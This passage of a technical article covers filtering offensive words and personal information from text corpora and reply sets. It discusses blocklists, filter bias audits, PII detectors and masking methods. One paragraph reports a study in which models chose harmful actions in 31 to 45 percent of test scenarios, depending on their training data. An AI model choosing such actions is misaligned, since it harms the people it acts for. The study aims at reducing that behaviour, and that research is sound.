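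Masking keeps more text, but a model trained on masked insults still learns how insults begin, and it may finish the sentence with a word that isn't on the list. Escalating a match to a person or a classifier results in fewer mistakes, but it takes time and someone has to read the matches.

A generative system can also ban words while the model writes. Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests how to continue a sentence as the user types, worked this way. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) explain in *Gmail Smart Compose* that the program searches word by word, much as Smart Reply does but without a list of approved sentences. At each step, it can drop any offensive or otherwise unwanted word. The check is fast, which mattered because nine out of ten requests had to finish within 60 milliseconds.

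Banning a word doesn't stop the model from producing an insult. After "You are such an", a model that cannot write "idiot" picks the next most likely word, which may be an insult missing from the list. If most of the probability was on banned words, it is safer to withhold the whole suggestion. The check also has to work on complete words, because an insult can be made of pieces that are harmless separately. Smart Compose built words from such smaller pieces for Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese.

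Chen and colleagues also used a very short blocklist for a different problem. When a user wrote about meeting an investor, the model suggested "Did you want to meet him", but for a nurse it suggested "her". Google removed every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun. This also blocked many correct suggestions, but it did little harm because a user who gets no suggestion can still type the sentence.

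### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to show how the measures fit together. A corpus has 1,000,000 sentences, 1 percent of them offensive. A blocklist has a recall of 60 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, meaning it flags one harmless sentence in 200. The program removes every sentence with a match.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
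| Harmless | 4,950 | 985,050 | 990,000 |
| Total | 10,950 | 989,050 | 1,000,000 |

The list removes 10,950 sentences, of which 55 percent are offensive. It misses 4,000 offensive sentences, which make up 0.4 percent of the remaining text. Nearly half of the removals are mistakes, even with a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, because harmless sentences outnumber offensive ones by 99 to 1. A person who spent ten seconds on each removed sentence could find these mistakes in about 30 hours, but would not find the 4,000 offensive sentences that the list missed.

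Precision also depends on how common offensive text is to begin with. If p is the offensive share, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If only 0.1 percent of sentences are offensive, the same list's precision falls to about 11 percent. A list that performs well on an internet forum can therefore do badly on office mail, where people insult each other less, even if it wrongly removes the same proportion of harmless sentences. For the same reason, when a second list runs after a good first one, a larger share of its removals will be mistakes.

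### What the C4 list removed

C4 is the best documented case of over-removal. Google deleted every page that contained any word on the list. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this step and compared the two versions. The blocklist had cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion, a loss of about 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the text. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, as one would expect, because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

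To see what the deleted pages were about, the researchers sorted a random sample of 100,000 into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. Much of what the list removed was clearly not the pornography that its vocabulary suggests. The remaining 69 percent may not all have been harmless, though, since a page about politics can be hateful.

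Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted, because they tend to contain the word "sex" and one occurrence was enough to remove a page. The researchers read a small sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

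The blocklist also removed a larger share of pages in some dialects than in others. A statistical model assigned each page to the variety of English it most resembled. The list had removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets and assigned very few web pages to the first two groups, so it may have misclassified many pages. Still, the errors would have to be very one-sided to produce a gap that large. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists when building corpora from the web.

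### The audits of 2025 and 2026

Stranisci and Hardmeier later compared seven filters, including the C4 list, on five samples of about 103,000 web documents each. They counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed. The C4 list removed between 1.6 and 4.2 percent, depending on the group, while the Hatebase list and three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1 percent. The C4 list removed mentions of Western women at the highest rate, and the most common occupation among the women removed was pornographic actor. Some of this gap therefore comes from the list working as its makers intended, although it still leaves women less represented in the corpus.

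Replacing a blocklist with a classifier does not settle what counts as offensive, because classifiers can disagree. One flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that another flagged. A text-quality filter that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia removed 15 percent of the sentences but left about nine in ten of those that the other filters flagged as harmful.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined four filters (the C4 list, the Hatebase list and two classifiers) and three guardrail models, which are language models that check the prompts or answers of a system in use. Two linguistics students read 500 of the study's sentences and decided whether each should be removed. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the text the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the guardrails flagged.

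These figures do not measure the filters' normal precision, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and such sentences are harder than most. The two students also disagreed on 15 percent of the sentences. They had to weigh the harm of keeping a text in a training corpus against the harm of losing it, which led them to keep things no mail program should suggest. One student wanted to keep an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented. The result is still strong evidence that a list match alone is a poor reason to delete web text.

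The audit also found differences between groups. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8 percent of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). These percentages are much higher than the few percent in the 2025 test because they leave out sentences that no filter flagged. For the same reason, they don't measure how likely an ordinary sentence about a transgender person is to be removed.

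All three guardrails also flagged mentions of transgender people more often. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3 percent of them, against 43.6 percent for the comparison group. The Hatebase list flagged them less often, at 3.5 percent against 5.7 percent, because it has no vocabulary related to transgender people. The two classifiers' rates barely differed between the groups, but one of them, HateBERT, flagged only 0.1 percent of either group, so its equal rates are weak evidence of fairness. A developer who replaces a word list with a modern guardrail may therefore keep much of the same bias, and has to measure it separately for each group.

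### What a mistake costs

For a response set, it makes sense to use a broad blocklist and accept many false positives. The evidence against blocklists comes almost entirely from large web corpora, which are a different case. If a list wrongly removed 0.5 percent of the 36,997 sentences in the English response set of Zhang and colleagues, that would be about 185 sentences. Most would have a close substitute, since a user who can't tap "Damn good idea!" can probably tap "Great idea!" instead. A curator can read all 185 in half an hour and restore the good ones. But an insult that the list misses may be shown to strangers many times.

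The same rate does more damage in a training corpus. Half a percent of the 48.75 million English pairs that Zhang and colleagues collected is about 244,000 pairs, too many for anyone to check. The losses are also greater for some subjects and some people, as they were in C4. A model trained on little African American English will be worse at answering people who write it, and adding a few sentences to a list afterwards won't fix that. But one offensive sentence among millions may have no visible effect on a model whose output passes through another filter.

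In most cases, the developer should use only the first tier of the list on training text and all three tiers on the response set. But if the response set loses every reply with the word "gay", no close substitute will remain, and some people will find that the program has no suitable replies about their lives. Training text still needs strict filtering of slurs if the model writes freely and nothing checks its output.

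### Lists as a cheap first stage

A list can also be used to select texts for closer review. O'Brien and colleagues passed any document with fewer than two of their 6,178 terms, which cleared about 91.6 percent of the main training corpus with a simple word search. The full version of their method runs a classifier on the remaining documents to determine which to remove.

Requiring two terms instead of one prevents many false alarms. In the earlier example of a document with 50 harmless sentences, the chance of at least one accidental match was 22 percent, but the chance of at least two is about 2.6 percent. The gain will usually be smaller in real documents because related words tend to occur together. For example, a medical article that contains one listed term probably contains several.

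On its own, the list caught 98 percent of the target documents in two tests, with a precision of 58 percent in one and 44 percent in the other. About a third of the documents in the larger test were targets, far more than in ordinary web text, so precision in use was probably lower. Adding the classifier partly made up for this. In the last stage of training, which used a smaller and more scientific corpus, the list alone removed 9.36 percent of the documents, while the list and classifier together removed 4.96 percent, keeping nearly half of those the list alone would have removed. Running both steps on the whole corpus would have added 0.83 percent to the computation needed for training.

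Adding the classifier did not make the filtering less effective. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that were hard to guess, where random guessing would score 25 percent, the unfiltered model scored 43.2 percent. The model whose training data was filtered with the list alone throughout scored 34.7 percent, and the one whose data also went through the classifier in the last stage scored 33.9 percent. Filtering had no noticeable effect on unrelated abilities, and the missing knowledge stayed hard to restore even after 10,000 steps of further training on biological text. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. A reply system has the same gap, since a model that never learned an insult can copy it from the message it is answering.

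Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used a list without a classifier. To test whether a model behaves worse after training on text about AI systems that behave badly, they removed most text about AI from a training corpus. Some of their 685 terms, such as "HAL 9000", were enough on their own to remove a document. Others worked only in combination, so a word such as "robot" had to occur in the same document as one such as "kills" or "dangerous". Combinations are useful for insults too, because "you" and "pathetic" together are more suspicious than "pathetic" alone.

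The researchers designed the list to catch all 230 documents about hostile AI or other hostile beings in a collection of 529 that they had labelled. Its recall there is weak evidence of its recall on new documents, because they chose the terms with those 230 in view. A fair estimate would need a second labelled collection that nobody had consulted while writing the list. Aiming for full recall also made the list too broad. It flagged 9.30 percent of the main corpus and 7.88 percent of a smaller one used later in training. The documents it removed from the smaller corpus included a news report about a public discussion of military ethics and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course. Tice and colleagues thought the method was probably unsuitable for production.

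Before any further training in how to behave, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action in 45 percent of the test scenarios and the filtered model in 31 percent. The two scored similarly on general ability tests. A third model, trained on the unfiltered corpus with about one percent of artificial documents about well-behaved AI added, chose the harmful action in only 9 percent. Similarly, adding examples of polite answers to rude messages may improve a reply system's politeness more than deleting additional rude text would.

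The two-stage method needs a lower threshold for replies. A short reply rarely contains two listed words ("You are such an idiot" contains one), so a single match should be enough to send it to the classifier. The list should also be broader than one used to delete text directly, because the classifier receives only text that matches the list. If the list has a recall of 60 percent and the classifier recognizes 90 percent of the offensive sentences it receives, together they catch only 54 percent. The biology list could reach 98 percent recall because papers on viruses can hardly avoid technical terms, whereas people can be cruel without using any listed word.

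## Detecting personal information with patterns, name lists and models

A blocklist works because people repeat the same insults. Phone numbers, addresses and surnames vary between messages, so a filter for personal information has to recognize a kind of text instead of a particular word. The detectors that need the least computation check only the format of a string, while those that need more also use the words around it. Scrubbing systems often run several detectors and mask whatever any of them finds.

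### Patterns

A regular expression is a formula for a sequence of characters. This one describes a common way of writing US phone numbers:

`\b\d{3}[-. ]\d{3}[-. ]\d{4}\b`

Each `\d` stands for a digit, and the number in braces is how many digits to expect. The square brackets allow one hyphen, dot or space, and `\b` marks the edge of a word or number.

The pattern finds the number in "Call me on 412-555-7310" but misses "+14155550182", which has no separators. It also flags "Your order number is 300-482-1177", because it doesn't check for the words "order number".

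A question mark after each separator makes the separator optional, and `1?` at the start allows for the country code. This looser pattern finds "+14155550182", but it also flags every other run of ten digits, including Unix timestamps, the counts of seconds that computers write into logs and error messages. Neither version finds "Call me on 555 0142", which has no area code.

Requiring certain text nearby can make a pattern more precise. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern that matches a date only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so it doesn't match years of employment. Another matches a ZIP code only after a two-letter state code, and replaces only the ZIP code. All the paper's patterns are for US formats, so a mail service in India would have to write its own for Indian phone and identity numbers.

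### Checksums

Card numbers have a built-in test, the Luhn checksum. To check 4111 1111 1111 1111, a program starts at the right and doubles every second digit, subtracting 9 from any result above 9. The doubled digits are an 8 and seven 2s, which add up to 22. The other eight digits are all 1s and bring the total to 30. The number passes because 30 is divisible by 10. One in ten arbitrary 16-digit numbers passes, so the test removes about nine out of ten false alarms caused by numbers such as order numbers. International bank account numbers have a stricter test, which only about one in 97 arbitrary numbers passes. US phone numbers and Social Security numbers have no checksum.

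Relying on the checksum can also miss real information. If a customer mistypes one digit, the number fails although the other fifteen are real. "My credit card number ends in 4327" contains too few digits to test. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, therefore trained their detector to flag any number that the text presents as a card number, and left the checksum to a later step. For scrubbing, a sensible rule is to leave a number that fails the checksum in the text only if no word such as "card" or "payment" is near it.

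### Name lists

Names have no fixed format. Early programs for cleaning medical records, such as Latanya Sweeney's Scrub system of 1996, combined patterns with lists of known names. A filter with "Will", "Mark" and "May" on its list will mask ordinary words in "Will you mark it for me?" and "May I call you?" If the filter requires a capital letter, it will leave "mark" alone but still mask "Will" and "May", and it will miss the name in a hastily typed "ask mark". The list may also lack rare surnames. Treating any two capitalized words in a row as a name would catch more of them, but it would also mask "Shift Supervisor" and "Northwind Logistics".

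A short list of names for each conversation works better. A mail program can take the names of the sender and recipients from the address lines. Yashwant and colleagues use a similar rule for résumés, where the program already has the person's name and searches for the full name and each part of it, ignoring capitals. In mail, this would catch the names in most greetings and signatures with almost no computation. It would still mask the word "will" throughout the mail of anyone called Will, and it would miss the names of other people mentioned in the messages.

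### Named-entity recognition

A named-entity recognition model marks the names of people, places and organizations in text. It learns from sentences with labelled names, and it uses the neighbouring words as well as the name itself. It can therefore recognize a surname it has never seen, and may correctly treat "Mark" as a name and "Will" as a verb in "Will Mark be there?"

Presidio, an open-source tool that Microsoft originally developed, combines such a model with patterns, checksums and context words. The model usually comes from spaCy, a free language-processing library. Presidio scores each detection, and users set the threshold above which it counts. Stantchev (2026), in *Hardening x402*, notes that these scores are rules of thumb, not probabilities. Pattern matches get a fixed score of 0.85, or 1.0 if a checksum confirms them. Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 hardly changed Stantchev's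 results.

Models make mistakes that patterns do not. In the résumés, spaCy labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, and it sometimes extended a name across a line break into the address. Yashwant and colleagues cut off every detected name at the line break and wrote a stop-list, which cancels any detected name that contains a listed word. However, if "jack" is on the list, a colleague called Jack will go unmasked.

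Names are too common to leave out. Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026), in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, cite an analysis in which names made up 97.3 percent of the personal information that Presidio detected in C4. They also note that the developers of Dolma, a very large training corpus, used only regular expressions, for speed. A mail corpus is rarely large enough to require this. On texts averaging 523 characters, Yashwant and colleagues measured a median time per text of 0.2 milliseconds for patterns, 13.5 for patterns plus spaCy's name recognition, and 37.6 for Presidio. At those speeds, processing the 238 million messages in Google's Smart Reply corpus on one processor core would take about 13 hours, 37 days and 104 days respectively. With 100 cores, Presidio would finish in about a day.

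### Three tests of patterns and models

Yashwant and colleagues compared four designs on 100 synthetic résumés. Each résumé contained nine pieces of personal information, 900 in total. The design that used patterns and the known-name rule caught 800 of them, or 88.9 percent. It missed only the name of the reference on each résumé. The other three designs, Presidio and two combinations of patterns with name recognition, each caught all 900. None of the four masked any of the 600 job terms that were supposed to stay.

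The 88.9 percent follows from the résumé layout, in which one item in nine was a name the program had not been given. If every résumé had listed three references with phone numbers, the same design would have caught 10 of 13 items, or 77 percent. With the original layout but no known-name rule, it would also have missed the applicant's first name and surname, and caught only six of nine items.

The perfect scores are just as specific to this data. Software generated all the résumés from one template, choosing from ten first names, ten surnames and five reference names, so the hundred missed names were five names repeated. The template also put each reference on a separate line, before a job title. Yashwant and colleagues expect all their designs to miss some items in messy real text.

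Name recognition did much worse in Stantchev's test, which used 2,000 synthetic records of payments by AI agents, each with a web address, a description and a reason for the payment. Patterns alone found every email address, card number, bank account number and Social Security number. They found none of the names and 78.1 percent of the phone numbers, missing those in the compact international format. Adding Presidio's name recognition and broader phone detection raised recall to 96.9 percent for phone numbers but only 55.1 percent for names.

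The same spaCy model found every name in the résumé test. The payment records contained names outside sentences, in forms such as "/records/john-smith/summary", "J.Smith" and just "Aisha". Mail and chat contain similar fragments, including initials in signatures, usernames in links and first names in lower case. Name recognition will probably work much better on full sentences than on these fragments.

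The third test used scans of real paper documents. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, examined a collection of 400,000 pages that US tobacco companies had released because of lawsuits. They ran Presidio, which is free, and three commercial detectors on 1,773 documents that people had already labelled. For Social Security numbers, Presidio had a recall of 97 percent, Google 93, Amazon 77 and Microsoft's Azure service 70.

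Coverage was a bigger problem. Larson and Leach wanted to find eleven kinds of sensitive information, but only two of the eleven, Social Security numbers and ages, were supported by all four detectors, and seven were supported by none. The detectors also could not separate home addresses from business addresses. People eventually went through the whole collection by hand and found sensitive information on 15,956 pages. A detector's recall for an unsupported type is likely to be close to zero, so anyone choosing one should first check which types it supports.

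### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a model for detecting personal information. Anyone can download it and run it on a laptop, so a company can clean private mail without sending it to an outside service.

Privacy Filter began as a generative language model similar to OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that labels every token (a word or piece of a word), and let the model use the text on both sides of a token. The model has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only about 50 million for any one token because each of its eight layers sends a token to just four of 128 small subnetworks. It can process up to 128,000 tokens at once.

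Privacy Filter looks for eight kinds of information: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, as well as account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Each kind has four labels, which mark the beginning, inside or end of an item, or an item of a single token. One more label marks ordinary text, for a total of 33. In "Call Maya Chen today", "Maya" should get the label for the beginning of a name and "Chen" the label for the end. Choosing the most likely label for each token separately could produce an end label without a beginning label, so the program uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the most likely sequence of labels in a valid order. Developers can adjust this search to mask more readily, which raises recall and lowers precision.

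OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to mask private information and leave public information alone, but the two are hard to tell apart. In a sample email that OpenAI published with the model, Privacy Filter masks the names, the email address and the phone number, but also the date of a product launch and the number of a project file, neither of which identifies anybody.

### The model card's scores and stress tests

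de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, report a recall of 98.0 percent and a precision of 94.0 percent on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six languages. Many of the apparent false alarms were real personal information that the benchmark's makers had failed to label. GPT-5.4 identified about 10,000 such cases, and human reviewers agreed with it on all 100 that they checked. Leaving these cases out raised precision to 96.8 percent. This correction could not reveal items that both the benchmark's makers and Privacy Filter had missed, so true recall may be lower than the reported figure. In a separate test on program code, Privacy Filter found 96.5 percent of the tokens in passwords and other secrets, but a quarter of the tokens it flagged were harmless.

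The stress tests are more useful for filtering short messages. De Bourcy and colleagues placed the same kinds of items in simple English sentences, with a clue before the item ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"), a clue after it, or no clue. This table gives the recall for each.

| Type of information | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
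| Person's name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Account number | 100% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
| Web address | 94.2% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Date | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Password or other secret | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All types | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

In a conversation, the message often contains the clue to what a number in the reply means. For example, someone asks "What's your number?" and the reply is only digits. Running the detector on each reply separately makes such numbers harder to identify, because the search leaves out the message. Developers can keep that context by joining the message and reply before the search and separating them afterwards.

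The table also shows that an average can be uninformative, because it depends on the mix of items as well as the detector. Suppose that 90 percent of the items in a corpus are email addresses and 10 percent are phone numbers, all without clues. At the rates in the last column, Privacy Filter would find about 90 percent of the items. If the proportions were reversed, it would find 38 percent.

Clues also become less useful with distance. In one test, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later. Recall fell as the gap between the two messages grew. De Bourcy and colleagues think the training data contained too few examples like this. The model's design also limits how far away a clue can be. If each of the eight layers attends to only 128 tokens in each direction, the limit is 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens.

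Unusual formats cause further misses. Recall was 63.1 percent for items with odd spacing and 67.4 percent for numbers written out in words. It was 69.4 percent for items spelled in the phonetic alphabet, where precision fell to 27.3 percent because words such as "charlie" and "oscar" look like names. Writing "[dot]" in a web or email address hardly hid it, with recall at 97.6 percent.

### An independent evaluation

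Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model on 32 datasets and obtained much lower scores. The main measure was F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

These are the results for six English datasets of personal information, with Presidio for comparison.

| Text | Presidio F1 | Privacy Filter F1 | Privacy Filter precision | Privacy Filter recall |
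|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy, general | 0.431 | 0.855 | 0.862 | 0.849 |
| Kiji, customer support | 0.430 | 0.596 | 0.462 | 0.841 |
| Nemotron, general | 0.438 | 0.559 | 0.464 | 0.704 |
| Gretel, financial documents | 0.388 | 0.554 | 0.638 | 0.490 |
| SPY, medical questions | 0.273 | 0.464 | 0.324 | 0.818 |
| SPY, legal questions | 0.285 | 0.453 | 0.314 | 0.814 |

De Bourcy and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.960 on the AI4Privacy benchmark. Much of the difference from Uppala's result comes from the scoring. They counted tokens, while Uppala counted an item only if its first and last characters were exactly right. If a dataset labels "Maya" and "Chen" separately and the detector masks "Maya Chen" as one item, exact scoring counts two misses and a false alarm, even though the whole name is masked. When de Bourcy and colleagues count exact items, their F1 falls to 0.926. They also cleaned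 up the benchmark's labels before scoring, whereas Uppala used the original labels on a sample of 2,000 texts.

Another reason for the low precision on SPY is that its makers labelled only information about the person asking the question. Masking the name of that person's doctor therefore counts as a false alarm, although someone scrubbing mail would want it masked. Privacy Filter has a real weakness on the financial documents, where it missed half of the labelled items. According to Uppala, the missed items were often employers' names and descriptions of benefits, which the filter's eight categories do not cover well.

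Token recall is the best of these measures for scrubbing because it shows how much personal text stays behind. Exact scoring penalizes harmless differences in where an item begins and ends. Counting any overlap as a hit gives full credit to a detector that masks "Maya" but leaves "Chen".

A developer with some labelled examples can do better than the released Privacy Filter. De Bourcy and colleagues trained it further on a tenth of SPY's training data, which raised its F1 there from 0.545 to 0.962. Uppala trained an older model, XLM-RoBERTa, and found that about 500 labelled examples were enough to beat the released Privacy Filter on AI4Privacy. On French, German and Spanish customer support, 100 were enough. The true number may be higher, because Uppala accepted overlapping matches for XLM-RoBERTa but required exact ones for Privacy Filter. With only 100 examples, labelling text as personal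 or not gave an F1 of 0.634, against 0.360 with 17 separate types.

### When benchmarks disagree

*REDACT*, by Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), is a benchmark of 13,427 synthetic texts with 51 types of information in 25 languages. On a sample of 1,000 texts, with overlaps counted as hits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 0.636, GPT-4.1 0.597, Privacy Filter 0.512, GLiNER 0.320 and Presidio 0.195. The scoring rule can change which detector looks better. With exact scoring, Privacy Filter dropped to 0.171, below GLiNER, a smaller model, which scored 0.293.

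Vats and colleagues also measured recall separately for highly sensitive information, such as religion, health, criminal records and dates of birth. Presidio found 7 percent of it, Privacy Filter 57 percent, GPT-4.1 74 percent and Claude 77 percent. Much of Privacy Filter's score came from its broad labels for account and identity numbers, and it still did poorly on religion. GPT-4.1 and Claude may have scored higher because the synthetic texts tend to state such facts plainly.

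Some of the misses in this benchmark would harm nobody. Presidio found only 7 percent of the items that Vats and colleagues classed as obfuscated, but that class includes names already replaced with "REDACTED". Its 2 percent recall for partial items, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an identity number, is more worrying because these can still help identify a person.

*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) reports even lower scores. It combined ten public datasets and tested eight systems, the best of which, Presidio, had an F1 of 0.1385. These scores don't show how much personal information the systems miss, because 873 of the 3,383 items in the test were labels from company accounts, such as revenue and assets, which are not personal information. The category for people also included gender, height and eye colour as well as names. Presidio's F1 for email addresses was only 0.13, although patterns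 found every one in Stantchev's test. Errors in matching the labels and boundaries of the ten datasets probably explain part of this difference.

Even on a careful benchmark, a detector's score depends on how the data is labelled. AI4Privacy labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Hsu and Berlin had GPT-5 Mini relabel the data and kept only items whose type was clear from the context. Their detector's recall for Social Security numbers was 23.7 percent under the old labels and 92.3 percent under the new ones, with the same output. Requiring a clear type makes sense for a company that treats passport and phone numbers differently. The old labels may be a better guide for a response corpus, because an unexplained code in private mail should probably be removed whatever its type.

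Before comparing recall, Hsu and Berlin set each detector's threshold so that it raised false alarms on no more than 0.1 percent of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. This step is worth copying because it prevents a detector from winning by flagging everything. The ranking still depended on the data. Privacy Filter found more of the phone numbers in AI4Privacy than their much smaller model (94.8 percent against 90.4) but fewer of those in Nemotron (86.6 percent against 99.5). Their model has no category for names, so it would need a separate name detector.

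### Languages and scripts

Most detectors work best in English. In one of the model card's tests, which put a clue in front of every item, Privacy Filter's recall was 95.6 percent in English and ranged from 71.5 percent (Turkish) to 82.1 percent (Korean) in eleven other languages. The English examples appear to be the same 1,181 for which the table above gives a recall of 86.3 percent, and the model card does not explain the difference. Hsu and Berlin's model found 96.9 to 100 percent of card, Social Security and tax numbers in six European languages, but only about 65 percent in Hindi and Telugu.

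Names can be much harder to detect than numbers. Uppala tested Privacy Filter on people's names in news and encyclopedia text and found F1 scores of 0.397 in English, 0.268 in Hindi, 0.138 in Chinese, 0.038 in Persian, which uses the Arabic script, and 0.027 in Ukrainian. Italian scored only about 0.05 despite using the Latin alphabet. Uppala found that the number of pieces the model's software splits words into did not explain the pattern.

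Such texts mention many public figures, whom Privacy Filter should leave unmasked, so some of these misses may be correct decisions. But this applies to all the languages, so it does not explain why the Ukrainian score is about a fifteenth of the English one. De Bourcy and colleagues report recall of 85.6 percent in Arabic and 89.0 percent in Russian, but their synthetic texts also contain email addresses and numbers, which are easier to recognize than names in an unfamiliar script. Before using the model on Persian or Ukrainian mail, a developer should label a few hundred names and measure recall for names alone.

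### Deleting, masking or replacing

Once a detector finds an item, the program can delete the text around it, mask the item or replace it with an invented value.

Deletion gives the most protection when the detector finds only part of the information. If it finds the number in "Call Okafor on 412-555-7310" but not the surname, deleting the sentence removes both. Deletion may also remove a description that identifies someone without a name or number. But it also removes examples of people arranging calls, and every false alarm deletes a whole sentence or message–reply pair. On the customer-support texts, more than half of the items that Privacy Filter flagged did not match a labelled one, so deletion could discard a lot of harmless text.

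Masking replaces personal information and keeps the rest of the sentence. The simplest method replaces every piece of personal information with the same word, such as "REDACTED", but then "Priya asked Tom to call Priya's manager" becomes "REDACTED asked REDACTED to call REDACTED's manager", and the model can no longer learn who is who. Consistent placeholders help by giving each person a number, so that Priya is "PERSON_1" both times and Tom is "PERSON_2". This method can still give one person two numbers. In the system of Yashwant and colleagues, "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes "PERSON_1" and a later "Andre" for the same man becomes "PERSON_2".

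The numbering should restart with each conversation. If one number stood for the same person throughout the corpus, anyone with access could collect that person's messages and work out who wrote them, as the reporter did with AOL's user 4417749. A generative model trained on masked text will learn to write placeholders, so the program must either withhold any suggestion that contains one or fill in the placeholder from the current conversation.

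Replacing personal information with invented values keeps the text natural. Larson and Leach did this for their scanned pages and made sure, for example, that each invented ZIP code belonged to the state printed beside it. Replacement also helps protect a real Social Security number that the search missed, because it is hard to pick out among the invented ones. But for the same reason, a reviewer cannot recognize a missed number unless the program records its replacements. A generative model might also suggest an invented phone number that belongs to a real person. In the United States, developers can avoid this by using numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199, which are reserved for fiction.

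Larson and Leach found that neither replacing the items nor covering them with black or white boxes changed any of a classifier's decisions on 445 résumés. They did not test models that write text, for which the choice of method probably matters more.

For a response set, deletion is the obvious choice, because a reply containing someone's name or phone number is no use to anyone else. In training text, it is usually best to replace names and contact details with numbered placeholders. Pairs that contain a password or card number should be deleted entirely, because leaving part of the password or number in the text could do serious harm and the model learns little from these pairs.

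## Abuse without listed words: paraphrase and code words

A detector for personal information can look for a form, such as ten digits in a row or a capitalized surname, but abuse that avoids listed words often has no such form. Developers can lengthen the blocklist, use longer n-grams or train a classifier, and which of these helps depends on how the sentence conveys the abuse.

### Five kinds of miss

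The simplest way to get abuse past a word list is to alter the spelling, as in "You absolute id!ot". Listing the variants works badly because there are so many. A five-letter word with three plausible forms for each letter has 3⁵, or 243, spellings. Normalizing the text before the search deals with many of them at once. Searching for longer word n-grams doesn't help, because the change is inside a single word.

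Classifiers can recognize some misspelled abuse, but altered spelling makes them miss more of it. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short English sentences and sorted them into 29 tests, each of which checks one ability. They ran Perspective API, another commercial service and two classifiers based on BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for sorting text. Perspective recognized 98.6 percent of plain expressions of hatred for a group. It recognized 68 to 89 percent of hateful sentences with altered spelling, depending on the type of change, while the BERT classifiers recognized 38 to 70 percent. Normalizing text therefore makes sense for classifiers as well as for lists.

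Insult by paraphrase uses correctly spelled, harmless words, as in "You make a doorstop look quick." Adding "doorstop" to the list would mostly flag harmless text. The 4-gram "make a doorstop look" would catch this sentence and hardly any other, because other people will choose a different object for the comparison. Only a classifier has a chance of catching such insults, since it can learn what unflattering comparisons have in common.

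An implied stereotype can even be phrased as a compliment, as in "You're very punctual for a southerner," which insults southerners by assuming they are usually late. A pattern such as "punctual for a" would catch a few of these remarks, but a looser pattern would also flag "cheap for a laptop". A classifier catches more of them, but it can also flag harmless sentences. In training data, the names of some groups appear mostly in hateful sentences, so the classifier may learn to react to the name. Perspective flagged 85 percent of the implicitly insulting sentences in HateCheck, but also 46 percent of the positive sentences, such as "I love" followed by the name of a group.

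Coded terms also have an innocent meaning. Suppose some employees call their older colleagues "the museum" and ask, "Is the museum coming to lunch?" Listing "museum" would catch this question, but also harmless messages about school trips to museums. Listing a longer n-gram, such as "museum coming to lunch", helps a little because it rarely appears in messages about real museums. A classifier can recognize the term only if its training data contained the coded use or the rest of the conversation reveals the coded meaning.

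New slang is the only kind of unlisted abuse that a longer list can fully handle, but someone has to notice the new word first. If people start writing "Don't be such a grobble", adding "grobble" to the list catches the insult without removing anything innocent. Until then, a classifier may flag the sentence based on the words around it. Listing the 4-gram "don't be such a" could also catch it, but would flag "Don't be such a stranger" too.

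HateCheck tests for only part of what a reply filter should catch. Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse of people for belonging to a protected group, so the correct label for "You make me sick", said to one person, is "non-hateful". A classifier with a perfect score on HateCheck would let that sentence through as a suggested reply. Most research on abuse without swear words also covers only abuse aimed at protected groups.

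### What remains after a blocklist

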